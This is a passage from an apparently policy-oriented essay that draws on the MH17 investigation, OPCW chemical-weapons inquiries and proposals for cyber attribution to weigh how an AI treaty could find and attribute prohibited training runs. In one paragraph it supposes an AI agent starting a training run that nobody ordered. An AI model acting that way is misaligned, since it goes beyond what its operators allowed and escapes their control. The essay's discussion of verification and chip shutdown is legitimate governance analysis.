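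On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Ukraine handed the air accident investigation to the Dutch Safety Board, since most of the victims were Dutch. In October 2015 the Board concluded that the warhead of a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile, had exploded beside the cockpit. It calculated that the launch site lay within an area of about 320 square kilometres, but left the exact position to others because determining it was outside the Board's mandate. Russia and Ukraine both had Buks, so the finding did not establish who had fired the missile.

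A separate team of police and prosecutors from five countries investigated that question. In 2016 it placed the launch site in territory held by pro-Russian separatists, and in 2018 it traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. The Netherlands and Australia formally held Russia responsible the day after the 2018 finding. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence and acquitted a fourth.

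The MH17 criminal team began work in 2014 without waiting for the Safety Board to finish, whereas the OPCW's IIT has to wait for the FFM. MH17 therefore shows that two bodies can investigate what happened and who was responsible at the same time. The criminal case still took more than eight years, but not because one investigation had to wait for the other.

The case also gives some support to the idea that a technical finding can narrow a political dispute. In the first days, Russian officials pointed to a Ukrainian fighter aircraft that they said was flying near the airliner. By 2015 the Russian company that makes the Buk also accepted that one had destroyed the airliner, though it disputed the type of missile and the launch site. From then on, the serious argument was about who had fired the missile. The Safety Board deserves only part of the credit, since the company took this position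 months before the Board's final report.

The no-blame rule suits only some AI cases. If an AI agent started a training run that nobody had ordered, the company's engineers might explain frankly how it happened, as long as nobody could use their statements against them. Officials who had ordered a secret run would have no such reason to talk. Investigators often won't know at the start which kind of case they have. Annex 13 deals with a similar uncertainty by requiring investigators who suspect unlawful interference to inform the security authorities. An AI agreement could copy that rule and let a second team start work the same day.

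### A cyber attribution body without governments

Governments and security companies usually name those responsible for cyberattacks, often on evidence that outsiders cannot see. In 2017 Microsoft called for an independent organisation to investigate attacks by states and publish the evidence. The same year, *Stateless Attribution*, a Microsoft-sponsored RAND report by John Davis, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of technical and policy experts, with no formal government representatives. The consortium would investigate major attacks at the victims' request and with their cooperation, and would publish its findings for others to review. Nearly a decade later, governments and companies still do most of the naming.

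Leaving governments out removes the veto, but it also removes any power to compel evidence. In many cyberattacks, the consortium would not need that power because the victim owns the attacked computers and can hand over the logs. In the stolen-account case, the software company in country B could share its own records but not those of the cloud company. If a developer trained a prohibited model on its own chips, there would be no victim to invite the experts in. Also, many of the best-qualified experts would work for the developer's competitors.

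Such a group might be more useful as a reviewer. After a treaty body or a government named a violator, the experts could examine the sealed logs in confidence and say publicly whether the evidence supported that conclusion. In the invented case, they would have a good chance of noticing that someone had logged in from an unusual place on day 1. The IIT has never had an outside check of this kind.

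### Which lessons from chemical weapons carry over

A finding that a prohibited run took place could outlast a dispute about who ordered it, as the FFM's findings outlasted the JIM. It would also have immediate uses. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, operators must switch off chips if the technical body can't get enough assurance about their use, and verification may include a means for the Council to disable chips remotely. Neither measure requires naming the violator. Chemical weapons investigators reported after the gas had dispersed, so their findings came too late to stop the attack.

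Different measures also require different evidence. Suppose investigators are 99% sure that a run took place in country A but only 60% sure that the company in country B ordered it. Being 99% sure of the run is enough to justify switching off the chips, but sanctions on the company depend on the 60% finding. A single verdict on the company would hide how strong the case was for switching off the chips.

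The argument about access applies less well to an AI agreement. The FFM needed permission to reach each site, whereas inspectors under an AI agreement might work permanently at large declared data centres, where an owner who shut them out would lose the use of its chips. The host would have more power to obstruct inspectors at an undeclared site. Even when inspectors can enter a building, an engineer who fears prosecution may say very little to an inspector with the power to accuse.

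Delay in naming the violator does more harm with AI than with chemical weapons. A chlorine attack may be over in an evening, but whoever has the model from a prohibited run can keep copying it. In the invented case, switching off the chips in country A on day 40 would not stop the thieves, because they took the model on day 29. If investigators name nobody, or name the company in country B, the thieves keep it. Finding the right people is therefore part of limiting the damage, and an answer from a second team several years later, as at Kafr Zeita, would be almost useless.

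Separating the finding of a violation from the naming of the violator can also help governments avoid blame. If investigators repeatedly report that an unknown user carried out a run, nobody faces consequences for the violations, and the host country can express regret each time. Other states would then have to rely on the host's promise not to permit such runs.

Sometimes the location of a violation leaves little doubt about who is responsible. If inspectors find a prohibited run in a bunker on a military base, a second inquiry into which state was responsible would mostly give that state more time. A commercial data centre is different because its customers may be anywhere. On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened restrictions meant to stop Chinese companies from reaching advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe,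 responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. A prohibited run at such a site may be evidence that the host failed to prevent it, but it is much weaker evidence of who ordered it.

Reasoning by elimination, which helped greatly to identify those responsible in Syria and Salisbury, would work for the largest runs. Few organisations own 100,000 AI chips, just as few armed forces in Syria had helicopters. But renting 1,000 chips for 29 days costs about $1.4 million, which a great many companies could afford. Investigators of smaller runs would therefore need customer records and witnesses, because knowing who had the means would not narrow the list of suspects much.

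The dispute over the OPCW's authority is relevant to an AI agreement. Russia and Syria could dismiss the IIT as illegitimate because member states had created its powers by a contested vote, long after the treaty came into force. Drafters of an AI agreement could write the power to name violators into the original text, before any state knows whether it will be the first to face an accusation. The United States and China might well refuse to let an international body name them. Even then, it would be worth pressing for a technical body that can announce a violation without their consent and must seal the logs on the day it first suspects one.
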